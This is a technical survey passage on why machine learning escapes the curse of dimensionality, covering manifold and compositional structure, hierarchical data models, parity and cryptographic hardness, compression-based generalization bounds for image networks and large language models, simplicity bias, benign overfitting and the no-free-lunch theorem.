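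- The Ricci curvature, which describes how fast the volume of a ball in the manifold grows with its radius, has a positive lower bound. The manifold then closes up like a sphere and has a limited diameter.

Under either condition, a polynomial number of examples is enough for almost every possible input to have one nearby. The learner can then copy the output of the closest example, because a network of limited size changes its output only gradually. The case where the reach grows exactly as √D is still open.

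Their experiments matched the theory. With inputs on a ten-dimensional sphere, a network trained on 1,000 examples had low test error at every ambient dimension they tried. With inputs on the one-dimensional winding curve, the network learned only when the ambient dimension was small, even with new examples at every training step.

Kiani and colleagues suspect that real data fall between these cases. They used the normal-bundle method, which can overestimate badly, to estimate the dimension of each class in a dataset of clothing images, and got values from 125 to 596. Their theorems assume a single dimension throughout, so neither the guarantee nor the hardness result applies directly to such data.

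The winding curve is also a problem for nearest-neighbour methods. Kpotufe discusses space-filling curves and notes that the method depends only on the local dimension once the neighbourhoods are small enough. On a curve of exponential length, making them that small takes an exponential number of examples.

### Learning when the inputs fill the whole space

In another experiment, Nakada and Imaizumi added random noise to the digits in up to 100 directions. With noise in 100 directions, the inputs had at least 100 dimensions, and under the formula that fits the clean digits, the error would fall as roughly n^(−0.03) or n^(−0.04). It fell as n^(−0.16), only a little more slowly than without noise. The noise does not affect which digit a picture shows, so most of the added directions are irrelevant to the answer.

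Wu and Maggioni (2026) put this idea into mathematical form in *The Manifold-Index Model*. They assume that the inputs fill a tube around an unknown m-dimensional manifold, and that the average output depends only on the point of the manifold nearest to the input. If the manifold is a curve, for example, the average output depends on the position along the curve and not on the distance from it. The inputs vary in all D directions, so an accurate estimate of their intrinsic dimension would be D.

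Wu and Maggioni's method starts by collecting inputs with similar outputs. Within a suitable radius, these inputs form a cloud that is wide across the tube, where the function is constant, and thin along the manifold, where it changes. Principal component analysis finds the m thinnest directions, which approximate the tangent space. The method then fits local slopes to improve the estimate and repeats this with progressively thinner neighbourhoods. Each neighbourhood extends across the whole tube, so one of width b along the manifold contains about n·b^m examples, compared with about n·b^D in an ordinary ball of radius b.

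For functions with s = 2, the squared error falls as n^(−4/(m+4)), up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes 2.8 times as much data when m = 2, 11 times as much when m = 10, and 3,400 times as much when m = 43. The method removes the curse of dimensionality in D but not in m.

Wu and Maggioni point out that a good exponent is not enough, because many theorems have constants that grow exponentially with D. In their theorem, for a fixed m, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with D and the number of outputs p. Unlike the theorems about deep networks, theirs also describes a procedure that someone can run, which takes about n²·D·(D+p)·log n steps. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels and ten outputs, this is around 2 × 10^16 steps, up to a constant factor, which is well within reach of modern computers.

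The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The tube's radius must be less than two thirds of the manifold's reach, and the noise in the outputs must be small. The manifold's volume, measured in units of its reach to the power m, must stay fixed as D grows, which excludes winding curves like Kiani and colleagues' curve. There must also be at least m outputs, and together they must change with movement in every direction along the manifold, except at finitely many points. A task with a single yes-or-no answer meets this condition only if the manifold is a curve.

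The model may be roughly right for photographs, where the position of each blade of grass rarely changes what the picture shows. Wu and Maggioni tested it on artificial curves and surfaces and on a simulated physical process that fits the model only approximately. Those tests do not show whether the labels of real photographs depend on a low-dimensional manifold, or whether that manifold's reach is large enough for the method to work.

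## Compositional structure as a second way past the curse

In Wu and Maggioni's model, the inputs vary in every direction, but the answer depends on only a few of those directions. A function that depends on all of its inputs can also be learnable from few examples if it has compositional structure, meaning that it is built from simpler functions that each depend on few variables. For example, a knockout tournament finds the largest of 1,024 numbers by comparing them two at a time. The result depends on all 1,024 numbers, but no step uses more than two. Because this structure is in the function, the inputs may fill all 1,024 dimensions.

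### Learners that only compare neighbours

Some methods cannot use such structure. *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* (Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, 2005) studies methods that compare a new input with stored examples. In the main case, the prediction is a constant plus a weighted sum of bell-shaped bumps, each centred on an example, so nearby examples count most. Along any straight line, a prediction with k bumps changes sign at most 2k times. Such a method therefore needs at least 500 examples to reproduce a regular wave with 1,000 sign changes, even though the wave has a very short formula.

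They found a similar limit for methods that spread known labels to unlabelled neighbours. Such a method cannot produce more separate regions of constant label than it has labelled examples. But the number of regions needed can grow exponentially with the intrinsic dimension of the data, even for a pattern as regular as a checkerboard.

Bengio and colleagues pointed out that other learners can still use the regularity of such functions. A short program can compute a wave, so a learner that prefers functions with short programs would need few examples to learn one. They offered this as evidence that better learners are possible, not as a practical method.

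### The rate of the hardest step

A deep network can exploit a composition because its layers can carry out the steps in order. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, counted the units (artificial neurons) that a network needs to approximate a function to within ε. For a function of 1,024 variables with s = 1 and ε = 0.1, a network with one hidden layer may need about 10^1,024 units. If the function combines its inputs in pairs, in a binary tree, a deep network whose connections include that tree needs about 100,000 units (1,023 × 100), up to a constant factor.

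The larger figure is a limit for smooth functions in general, and a particular composition might need far fewer units. But Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) proved in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* that a single hidden layer needs at least 2^n neurons to multiply n numbers. A deep network can multiply them in pairs with four neurons per multiplication, or about 4,100 neurons for 1,024 numbers.

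These results concern the size of the network. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, worked out the number of examples. Suppose the function consists of several levels of steps, and each step at a given level depends on at most t variables and has smoothness s. If s is at least 1 everywhere, each level has its own rate,

n^(−2s/(2s+t)),

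and a suitable deep network's squared error falls at the slowest of these rates, up to logarithmic factors. The hardest level sets the pace, and the total number of inputs does not appear in the exponent. Schmidt-Hieber also proved that no method can do better for every function of this kind.

In the tournament, t = 2 and s = 1 at every step, so the error falls as n^(−1/2), and halving it takes 4 times as much data. If the only assumption were that the whole function has s = 1, Stone's rate with D = 1,024 would apply, and halving the error would take 2^513 times as much data, or about 3 × 10^154. The grouping of the inputs does not have to be known in advance. The theorem requires only a network with enough layers and units and a suitable number of non-zero parameters.

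The gain depends heavily on the smoothness of the steps. When the smoothness s is below 1, a function can be infinitely steep at some points. At s = 0.5, for example, a change of 0.0001 in an input can change the output by 0.01. Composing such steps multiplies their smoothness values, so ten levels with s = 0.9 have an effective smoothness of 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Halving the error then takes about 15 times as much data. With ten levels at s = 0.8, it takes about 1,300 times as much, and at s = 0.5, 2^1025 times as much.

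Like the theorems for data on manifolds, this one gives no method for finding the best network. If training ends with a loss well above the lowest possible, the test error is about as large as the gap. The constants may grow with the number of inputs, and Schmidt-Hieber did not try to keep them small.

Not every method benefits from a composition. Suppose the output is a function of the sum of the inputs, again with s = 1. A deep network then needs 2.8 times as much data to halve the error. Wavelet methods, which add up localized wave-shaped functions from a fixed set, cannot beat Stone's rate, so with 1,024 inputs they need 2^513 times as much data to halve the error.

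### Independence between distant pixels

In an image, the simple parts may be small patches. In *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation*, Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam (2024) studied how to learn the probability density of images. They link each pixel to its close neighbours and assume that two regions are independent once the values of the pixels separating them are known. By a classical theorem, the density is then a product of functions, each depending on one group of mutually linked pixels.

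If the largest group has r pixels, the total absolute difference between the estimated and true densities shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/(2+r)) at best. The greyscale version of CIFAR-10 has 1,024 pixels. With links up to two pixels in every direction, the largest groups are three-by-three blocks, so r is 9. Halving the error then takes 2^11, or 2,048, times as much data, compared with 2^1,026 times without the independence assumption. The method that reaches this rate is far too slow to run. Vandermeulen and colleagues proved a rate of n^(−1/(4+r)) for a neural network, at which halving the error takes 8,192 times as much data.

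Their evidence for independence comes from plots of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. Adjacent pixels had similar values, but two pixels four columns apart looked unrelated once a pixel next to one of them was held near its typical value. Plots of pixel pairs cannot establish that whole regions are independent. For a larger photograph of 640 by 427 pixels, Vandermeulen and colleagues consider links of about six pixels more reasonable. The blocks are then seven by seven, so r is 49, and halving the error takes at least 2^51 (about 2 × 10^15) times as much data. A sharper camera would make this worse, because the same patch of the scene would contain more pixels.

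Independence and low intrinsic dimension are different kinds of structure. If 1,024 pixels were fully independent, the pictures would fill all 1,024 dimensions, but a learner could study each pixel separately. This may partly explain how Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli's network could learn despite the high local dimensions they measured.

### Reasons from physics

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick argue that real functions are compositional because of how the physical world works. In physics, the logarithm of the probability of a state is often a polynomial of degree two to four, things directly affect only their immediate surroundings, and the same laws apply everywhere. A general polynomial of degree two in 1,024 successive air pressure readings from a microphone has 525,825 coefficients. If only neighbouring readings interact, about 2,048 remain, and if the interaction is the same at all times,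 three remain.

The physical world also produces data in stages. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a choice between cat and dog determines the animal's likely shape and colouring, these and its posture determine a picture, and a random background is then added. They proved that the best guess about the first stage can be computed by working backwards one stage at a time, so the ideal classifier is itself a composition. *Deep Learning and Hierarchal Generative Models* (2016) hypothesizes that deep learning methods suit data from branching processes, and biological evolution is a real process of that kind.

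Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a simple process can produce complicated data if some of its variables are hidden, and that locality has to be checked case by case. They expect drawings, text and music to resemble natural data more than they resemble random functions, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Their theorem also does not establish how hard each backward stage is to compute. For example, a message can be hard to unscramble even if every stage of scrambling it was easy.

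### Learning a hierarchy from labels

In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023), Cagnetta, Wyart and co-authors built a model of staged data that they could experiment on. Their Random Hierarchy Model starts with a label, such as "cat", and replaces it with a short string of s symbols (here s is a length, not smoothness). It then replaces each of these with s symbols from the next level, and so on for L levels. Every symbol has m possible replacements, which are synonyms of each other. The learner receives only the final string of s^L symbols and the label. Deep networks learned the task by forming internal representations that stay the same when one synonym replaces another.

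The researchers estimated that a deep network needs about m^L examples and a shallow one about m^(s^L). With pairs of symbols (s = 2), ten levels (L = 10) and four synonyms each (m = 4), the final string has 1,024 symbols. The deep network then needs about a million examples and the shallow one about 3 × 10^616.

Ren, Dandi and colleagues proved the estimate for deep networks, apart from smaller factors, in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026). They train the layers one at a time, from the bottom up. The bottom layer learns to predict the label from the first group of s symbols alone. Its predictions are poor, but synonymous groups give the same probabilities for the label, while other groups give slightly different ones. The output therefore identifies the symbol one level up that produced the group, and the next layer can repeat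 the procedure with those symbols.

At the bottom, the differences between these probabilities are only about m^(−L/2). An estimate from n examples has an error of about 1/√n, so detecting these differences takes about m^L examples. The figure for shallow networks is still a conjecture, though it agrees with experiments.

The proof covers a favourable case in which the network's connections match the grouping of the symbols and each group has only one possible parent. Most importantly, the label must be correlated with the lowest-level parts, because otherwise the bottom layer has nothing to learn from.

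### Whether the claim can be wrong

*Position* makes a much broader claim, that every function a computer can evaluate in a time that grows only polynomially with the length of the input is compositionally sparse. This means the function is a composition of a manageable number of steps with few inputs each. The proof writes out every operation in a run of a computer program. Each operation reads only a few symbols, so the result is a network of steps, each with a small, fixed number of inputs. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025, with GPT-5 listed as co-author) extends this to functions of continuous variables at any fixed precision, with at most three inputs per step. A small group of neurons can replace each step, so a deep network of manageable size can represent any such function.

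This makes the claim almost impossible to refute, because a counterexample would have to be a task that people or machines can perform but no efficient program can. Efficient programs compute only a tiny share of the 2^(2^n) yes-or-no functions of n bits, so the claim excludes almost all functions, but almost none that anyone would want a machine to learn. It covers recognizing cats and encrypting messages equally well, so it cannot be used to predict which tasks a network will learn.

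Errors can also grow with the number of levels. Under Poggio's bound on accumulated error, if each level can double the error in its input, ten levels can multiply a small error by up to 5,120 and a hundred levels by up to about 6 × 10^31. A learner would then have to learn the early levels far more accurately than the final answer. This does not happen in the tournament, because taking the larger of two numbers never increases an error.

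Narrower claims can be tested. Poggio and colleagues predicted that convolutional networks, the standard type for images, do well mainly because each unit takes input from only a small patch, not because the network reuses the same filter across the image. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without this reuse, and both kinds clearly outperformed fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. The prediction would have failed if the networks without reuse had done no better than the fully connected ones.

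### Short compositions that are hard to learn

Parity, whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd or even, can also be computed as a tournament. For 1,024 bits, this takes 1,023 steps, each of which checks whether exactly one of two bits is on. But unlike the largest number, parity can't be predicted from only part of the input, and someone who knows 1,023 of the bits still has only a 50% chance of guessing the answer. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a version of the Random Hierarchy Model in which no low-level feature helps to predict the higher ones. Its simplest form, which uses pairs of bits, is the parity problem.

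Learners that compare neighbours do badly on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s, because flipping any bit changes the answer. Bengio and colleagues proved that if a learner adds up Gaussian bumps of equal width centred on possible inputs, it needs bumps on at least half of all possible inputs to compute parity correctly. For 20 bits, that is 524,288 bumps. If the bumps can be centred anywhere, 21 are enough.

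Gradient descent fails on the hidden parities that Kiani and colleagues used, which depend on only some of the input bits. Schmidt-Hieber's fast rate still applies to a smoothed version of these functions, because they are compositions of simple functions that each take two inputs. The theorem therefore implies good results for the network with the lowest training loss, but the gradients give no information that would lead training to that network.

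A small change to the function can supply the clues. Staircase functions add parities of growing size, such as the parity of the first bit, of the first two and of the first three, so each term reveals part of the next. According to *Position*, gradient descent can learn such functions in polynomial time when it trains specialized deep networks layer by layer.

Cryptographic functions are even harder to learn. In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build functions that are easy to compute with a secret key but look random to any efficient observer without it. Their construction assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. *Position* explains that, as a result, no efficient algorithm can learn every small circuit from inputs and outputs alone, whatever kind of model it uses. With a 128-bit key and yes-or-no outputs,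 about 200 examples would almost certainly be enough to identify the key, but the learner would have to search through up to 2^128 keys. As with parity, the obstacle is computation, but here no algebraic shortcut is available if the assumption holds.

These cases show that a short composition is not enough for learning, but they do not show that ordinary tasks are hard. Lin and colleagues note that cryptographers try to make their output look random to defeat attempts to find patterns. Nobody designs pictures and speech to hide their patterns, so their parts usually give some clue to the whole.

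### Training on intermediate steps

The hidden parity problem becomes easy if each example also lists the running parity of the hidden subset after every bit. Each step is then a separate learning problem with two inputs, the previous parity and the current bit. When a bit is on, the running parity changes exactly when that bit is in the subset. With 20 random examples, the chance that at least one of the 1,024 bits is never on is about 0.1%, so the examples almost certainly reveal the whole subset.

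*Position* generalizes this into a theorem that any efficiently computable function can be learned if there is training data for each of its simple steps. Poggio gives a version for models that write one token at a time, as language models do. Each training example contains the whole computation, and the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the number of steps. This is consistent with the result on cryptographic functions, which applies to learners that see only inputs and outputs.

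However, somebody has to produce the record. Only a person with the key can write down the steps of a cipher, but people have already written down much of their working in arithmetic and law. *Position* suggests that this may explain why language models can reason, and why they do better when they write out intermediate steps before answering (chain of thought). Its account of chain of thought is a conjecture, and it lists as an open question how much intermediate information a learner needs.

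People cannot write down most of the steps they use to recognize a face or keep their balance. On such tasks, a learner has to find the steps itself, and Ren and colleagues' proof suggests it can if the simplest parts of the input already give some information about the answer.

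## Why large networks generalize from limited data

The theorems about manifolds and compositions mostly describe the network with the lowest training loss. A large network can usually reach zero training loss with many different settings of its weights, and with some of them it gives wrong answers on almost every new input. Structure in the data therefore explains why a good solution exists, but not why training finds it.

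### Networks that memorize random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained the same network twice on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, first with the correct labels and then with every label replaced by a random one. The network had about 1.6 million parameters and classified 100% of the training photographs as labelled both times. On new photographs it scored 85.75% after training on the correct labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

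Training on random labels required no change in settings and was slower by only a small constant factor. The networks could also fit images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95% of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

Classical theory guarantees a small gap between training and test error when a type of model is too limited to fit arbitrary labels. These networks can fit arbitrary labels, so the theory gives no such guarantee for them. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with two layers and 2n + D parameters can fit any labels on n examples, which for CIFAR-10 means 103,072 parameters. The usual precautions against overfitting don't explain the result either. Removing random cropping of the pictures and a penalty on large parameters lowered test accuracy only from 89.05% to 85.75%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still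 describes this as a puzzle, because the learning method "does not have a simple model class, yet generalizes well".

The experiment also shows that the intrinsic dimension of the data cannot explain generalization by itself. Both runs used the same photographs, so the intrinsic dimension was the same. Only the relation between photographs and labels changed, so any explanation of generalization has to take that relation into account.

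### Networks that fit in few bits

One explanation is that a network trained on real labels has a short description, even if it has millions of parameters. For a model chosen before seeing the data, the chance that its test error exceeds its error on n random examples by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²), by Hoeffding's inequality. Training picks the model after seeing the data, so a guarantee must cover every model that training might have picked.

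The solution is to fix a code in advance that gives each possible model its own string of bits, with no string forming the start of another. A model with a K-bit string gets a failure chance of δ·2^(−K), and these chances add up to at most δ over all models. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ·2^(−K) and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

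ImageNet has n = 1.28 million training images. A network with 25 million 32-bit parameters takes 800 million bits to store, so the square-root term in the generalization bound is 14.7. This makes the bound useless, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If the same network could be compressed to 100,000 bits, the term would be 0.165 (with δ = 0.05).

The bound distinguishes real labels from random ones. A random label from ten classes carries about 3.3 bits of information, so a network that has memorized such labels needs at least about 3.3 bits per example. The square root is then at least 1.07, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

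Neither D nor d appears in the formula, so if K stays fixed, halving the square root takes four times as much data in any dimension. The curse of dimensionality enters through K, because recording an arbitrary function with s = 1 to within ε takes roughly (1/ε)^d bits. With d = 43 and ε = 0.1, that is 10^43 bits. If a network classifies photographs well and fits in 100,000 bits, the function it computes is far from the worst case behind Stone's rate. Low dimension and compositional structure may both be reasons for this.

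### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, found a simple way to get short descriptions. They wrote the network's list of parameters as

θ = θ₀ + P·w,

where θ₀ is the random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix, and w is a much shorter list of numbers. Training adjusts only w. Anyone who knows the random seed behind θ₀ and P needs only w to rebuild the network.

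A small random subspace of a large network's parameters can contain a solution because the network has so many solutions. In three-dimensional space, a random line almost always meets a given plane but almost always misses a given line. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has 1,000 parameters in ten groups, where each group must add up to a given total. The ten conditions leave 990 free directions, so a random subspace of ten dimensions almost certainly contains a solution.

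"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" defines a problem's intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of dimensions a subspace of the network's parameters needs for training to succeed. On real tasks, training succeeds if the network reaches 90% of the baseline accuracy. The term "subspace dimension" avoids confusion with the dimension of the data.

| Task | Network | Parameters | Subspace dimension |
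|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST, pixels shuffled | Convolutional | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| MNIST, random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| ImageNet | Convolutional | 1,248,424 | Over 500,000 |

The data in the four MNIST rows have the same intrinsic dimension, about 14 by the neighbour-based estimates. Shuffling the pixels in the same way in every picture leaves the distances between pictures unchanged but destroys the local patterns that a convolutional network relies on, and the subspace dimension rises almost fivefold. With random labels, the subspace dimension rises to 3.8 per label. It therefore measures how well a network suits a task. Among 20 fully connected networks on MNIST, the subspace dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33 while the number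 of parameters varied by a factor of 24, so extra parameters mostly added solutions.

The measurement is rough. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the optimizer and on the loss threshold used to define success. In its experiments, networks that were trained normally and then had most of their parameters removed often reached a low loss with fewer parameters than training in random subspaces required.

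Starting from a trained model reduces the number much further. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, adapted language models to new tasks inside a random subspace. Adjusting only 207 numbers was enough to train RoBERTa-Large to detect whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 774 were enough for a similar task with pairs of questions. Larger models tended to need fewer numbers. These counts are for reaching 90% of full accuracy, which is a lenient standard for yes-or-no tasks because guessing already gets half the answers right.

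The bound treats the trained model as known in advance, so its hundreds of millions of parameters add nothing to K. At 32 bits per number, the bound adds 0.15 to the error on the question task, which has 363,000 examples. It adds 0.79 on the sentence task, which has 3,700 examples, and that is too large to be useful. Both figures apply only to models trained inside the subspace. They also don't explain why the original model learned so much that was useful, which is the harder question.

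### Guarantees for real networks

In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), Sanae Lotfi and colleagues calculated compression bounds for networks used in practice. They trained image networks in random subspaces and rounded the trained parameters to a few levels. One MNIST network fitted into 0.38 kilobytes. With a tighter version of the bound, they guaranteed at most 11.6% error on new digits.

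For language models, one must first decide what counts as an example, because the words in a text depend on each other. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, counted whole documents. There are few documents compared with parameters, so they had to compress GPT-2 drastically, and the compressed versions often wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted every token, using a theorem that allows each token to depend on the ones before it. With 1.2 trillion tokens, rounding each parameter of a Llama 2 model to two bits was enough to give a non-vacuous bound.

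| Model and task | Guaranteed error, at most | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 99% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 99.9% |
| GPT-2 small, next token, by document | 96.41% | 99.99% |
| Llama 2 7B, next token, by token | 47.50% | 99.99% |
| Llama 2 70B, next token, by token | 58.26% | 99.99% |

The Llama figures are impressive, but they bound only the average error on next tokens redrawn after the contexts in the data, not the error on new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different words can follow most contexts, so memorizing the observed words would not be enough. They add that this average error closely tracks the performance of GPT-2 models of different sizes on other tasks.

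The larger Llama model has the weaker guarantee, although it predicts text better. At two bits per parameter, the simple formula adds about 0.06 to the error of the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.20 to that of the 70-billion one. The image bounds are also tighter for smaller networks, although larger ones tend to generalize better in practice.

*Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) criticizes the image bounds on two grounds. First, much of the error they allow is the compressed network's error on its training images, which the original network classifies almost perfectly. The bound may therefore describe the compression method better than the original network. Second, the complexity term hardly changes with the number of examples, so the penalty falls as 1/√n on every dataset, easy or hard, although real datasets differ in how fast the error falls.

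The puzzle is less severe for the largest language models. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, note that a developer who divides a computing budget optimally between model size and data uses about one parameter for every 20 training tokens. In their worked example, the training loss is about 2 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), and their bound guarantees that the loss on new text is at most about 1.8 nats higher. Random guessing would give a loss of about 11. The observed gap is far smaller than 1.8, so the bound leaves most of the success unexplained.

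### A preference for simple functions

Compression bounds apply if training ends at a simple function, but they don't explain why it does. One answer is that networks are biased towards simple functions even before training. In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis repeatedly drew the parameters of a small network at random and recorded the function each draw produced. The network had seven on-off inputs, so there were 2^128 possible yes-or-no functions. Functions with short descriptions came up far more often than they would if all functions were equally likely.

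There are roughly 2^K functions with K-bit descriptions, so a weak preference for simplicity would still leave most of the probability on complicated functions. In 2025, Mingard, Louis and colleagues weakened the preference by changing the spread of the networks' starting parameters. Combining the measured preference with each function's fit to the data accurately predicted which functions trained networks learned. They concluded that networks succeed because the data are structured and the preference is just strong enough to cancel the growth in the number of functions with description length.

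Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found a similar preference in language models. They generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas and measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to each one. The probability fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula that produces the sequence, and larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences a higher probability. Even GPT-2 models with random parameters produced repetitive strings much more often than irregular ones.

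They also turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into small images and gave them to a network designed for photographs. The network did well, even though the columns of a table have no spatial arrangement and its built-in assumptions about images should therefore not have helped. A compression bound on its test error came close to the measured value.

Researchers disagree about how much of the preference comes from gradient descent. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a review, emphasizes the training method, which tends to reach particular solutions among the many that fit the data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that solutions that generalize well take up more of the parameter space. The best evidence for this view is an experiment in which researchers drew parameters at random until they found a network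 with low training loss. Networks found this way generalized about as well as trained ones, though the method is feasible only for small networks.

The intrinsic dimension of the data isn't directly part of this explanation, and "simple" has to be defined carefully. A very short program can compute a hidden parity, yet gradient descent can't learn the function. Networks are therefore biased toward functions that are simple in some narrower sense, which nobody has fully described.

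### Why fitting noise can be harmless

Real labels contain mistakes, and a network with zero training error has fitted those too. With one input variable, a curve through noisy points must bend to reach each one, which makes its predictions nearby worse. Fitting the same mistakes can harm predictions much less when there are many input variables.

Suppose each of n examples comes with M extra coordinates, each randomly +1 or −1. A linear model can fit an error e in one label by adding e/M times that example's extra coordinates to its weights. This changes the prediction for that example by exactly e, but the prediction for a new example by only about e/√M, because the M products of signs mostly cancel. If all n labels have errors of about size e, fitting them changes a new prediction by about e·√(n/M), which is 3% of e for 1,000 examples and a million extra coordinates.

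The same calculation explains double descent, in which test error falls, rises, and falls again as a model grows. The table shows the extra squared error due to label noise in linear regression with 1,000 examples and random features of equal strength. When several solutions fit the data perfectly, the method takes the one with the smallest weights.

| Parameters | Extra error, in multiples of the noise variance |
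|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 1.0 |
| 990 | 110 |
| 1,010 | 111 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 |

A model with about 1,000 parameters has essentially one way to fit the data, and it needs huge weights to reproduce the noise. With 10,000 parameters, many fits are possible, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise across many parameters, so each absorbs only a little.

The model must also learn the real pattern. If the pattern were spread evenly over all 10,000 features, the smallest weights that fit the data would capture only about a tenth of it. Fitting noise is therefore harmless only if the pattern lies in a few strong directions and the noise can be spread over many weak ones. Peter Bartlett and colleagues made this precise for linear regression in 2020.

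This explanation is awkward to combine with low intrinsic dimension because it treats high dimension as an advantage. The two conflict only partly, since a curved, low-dimensional set can extend in many straight directions, and a network's internal features add more. Still, Alexander Rakhlin and Xiyu Zhai proved in 2018 that if the number of input dimensions is fixed, one standard method for fitting noisy data exactly never approaches the best possible predictions, however many examples it gets. Noise also hurts deep networks. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, the networks still fit all the labels, but test error rose steadily.

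Wilson argues that none of this is peculiar to deep learning. One of his examples is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. It fits simple data with a simple curve and can also pass through pure noise. A Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, reproduces the experiment with partly random labels. Researchers described double descent as early as 1989. Wilson thinks a model should be able to represent almost anything but be mildly biased toward simple solutions, and that the bounds for such models have existed for decades.

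The examples show that a learner can fit random labels without being mysterious. But the polynomial prefers simplicity because someone chose a penalty that favors it, whereas nobody fully understands the preference for simplicity in large networks. Wilson calls it an open question why this preference seems to be stronger in larger networks.

He thinks networks are unusually good at learning their own measure of similarity. Two photographs of different faces turned to the same angle can be far apart in pixel values, but a network trained to predict the angle places them close together. This helps against the curse of dimensionality, because a method that compares raw pixels needs examples close to every new picture.

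### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved results that seem to rule out any general preference of this kind. If every possible yes-or-no labelling of a finite set of inputs is given equal weight, every learner's average accuracy on the inputs it has not seen is exactly 50%.

There are 1,024 possible ten-bit inputs. Suppose a learner has seen yes-or-no labels for 1,000 of them. The other 24 can be labelled in 2^24 ways, all consistent with the data. Each unseen input is labelled yes in half of these ways and no in the other half, so any guess about it is right in half of them.

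A second version, found in textbooks, concerns the worst case. For any learner given fewer examples than half the number of possible inputs, there is a task that some function solves perfectly but on which the learner has at least a 1/7 chance of an error of 1/8 or more. Black-and-white images of 784 pixels have 2^784 possible inputs, so this is the curse of dimensionality without a smoothness assumption to reduce it. Neither version involves distance between inputs, so neither depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data.

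Goldblum and colleagues reply that if every possible labeling gets equal weight, almost all of the labelings are noise. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of strings of a given length can be shortened by k bits or more, so the chance of saving even 100 bits on 50,000 random yes-or-no labels is below 10^(−29). Real labels are far more compressible. Goldblum's team used trained networks to compress the labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and many tabular datasets, and even after counting the size of the network itself, they could rule out that the labels were random.

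People also cite the theorem to argue that each kind of problem needs a learner designed for it. Goldblum and colleagues answer this with the compression bound. A program could try 100 million learners on a problem and keep the one that does best on 20,000 held-out examples. With 99% confidence, that learner's true error would be within 3.4 percentage points of its measured error. A single procedure could therefore choose a suitable learner for each problem, if the candidates include one and there is enough computing power to try them all.

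This reply answers the theorem as a general argument against machine learning, since almost none of the problems the theorem averages over resemble real ones. The reply doesn't show that every task a person can do has a description simple enough for a network to find. The datasets in these tests had already been collected and labelled for machine learning, so they probably favour problems that machines can learn.

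## The argument that training data can never cover the world

Goldblum and colleagues answered the no-free-lunch theorem using datasets that people had already collected and labelled. A critic can accept their answer and still argue that a learner is reliable only where it has examples, and that the world will always produce situations where it has none. These claims underlie a geometric argument about convex hulls, François Chollet's claim that neural networks only retrieve and blend what they have stored, and Landgrebe and Smith's case that minds and societies change too much for any sample to represent them.

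### Points outside the convex hull

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex set that contains them all. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. Under a common definition, a model interpolates when a new input lies inside the hull of its training inputs and extrapolates otherwise. Many people expect models to work well inside the hull and badly outside it.

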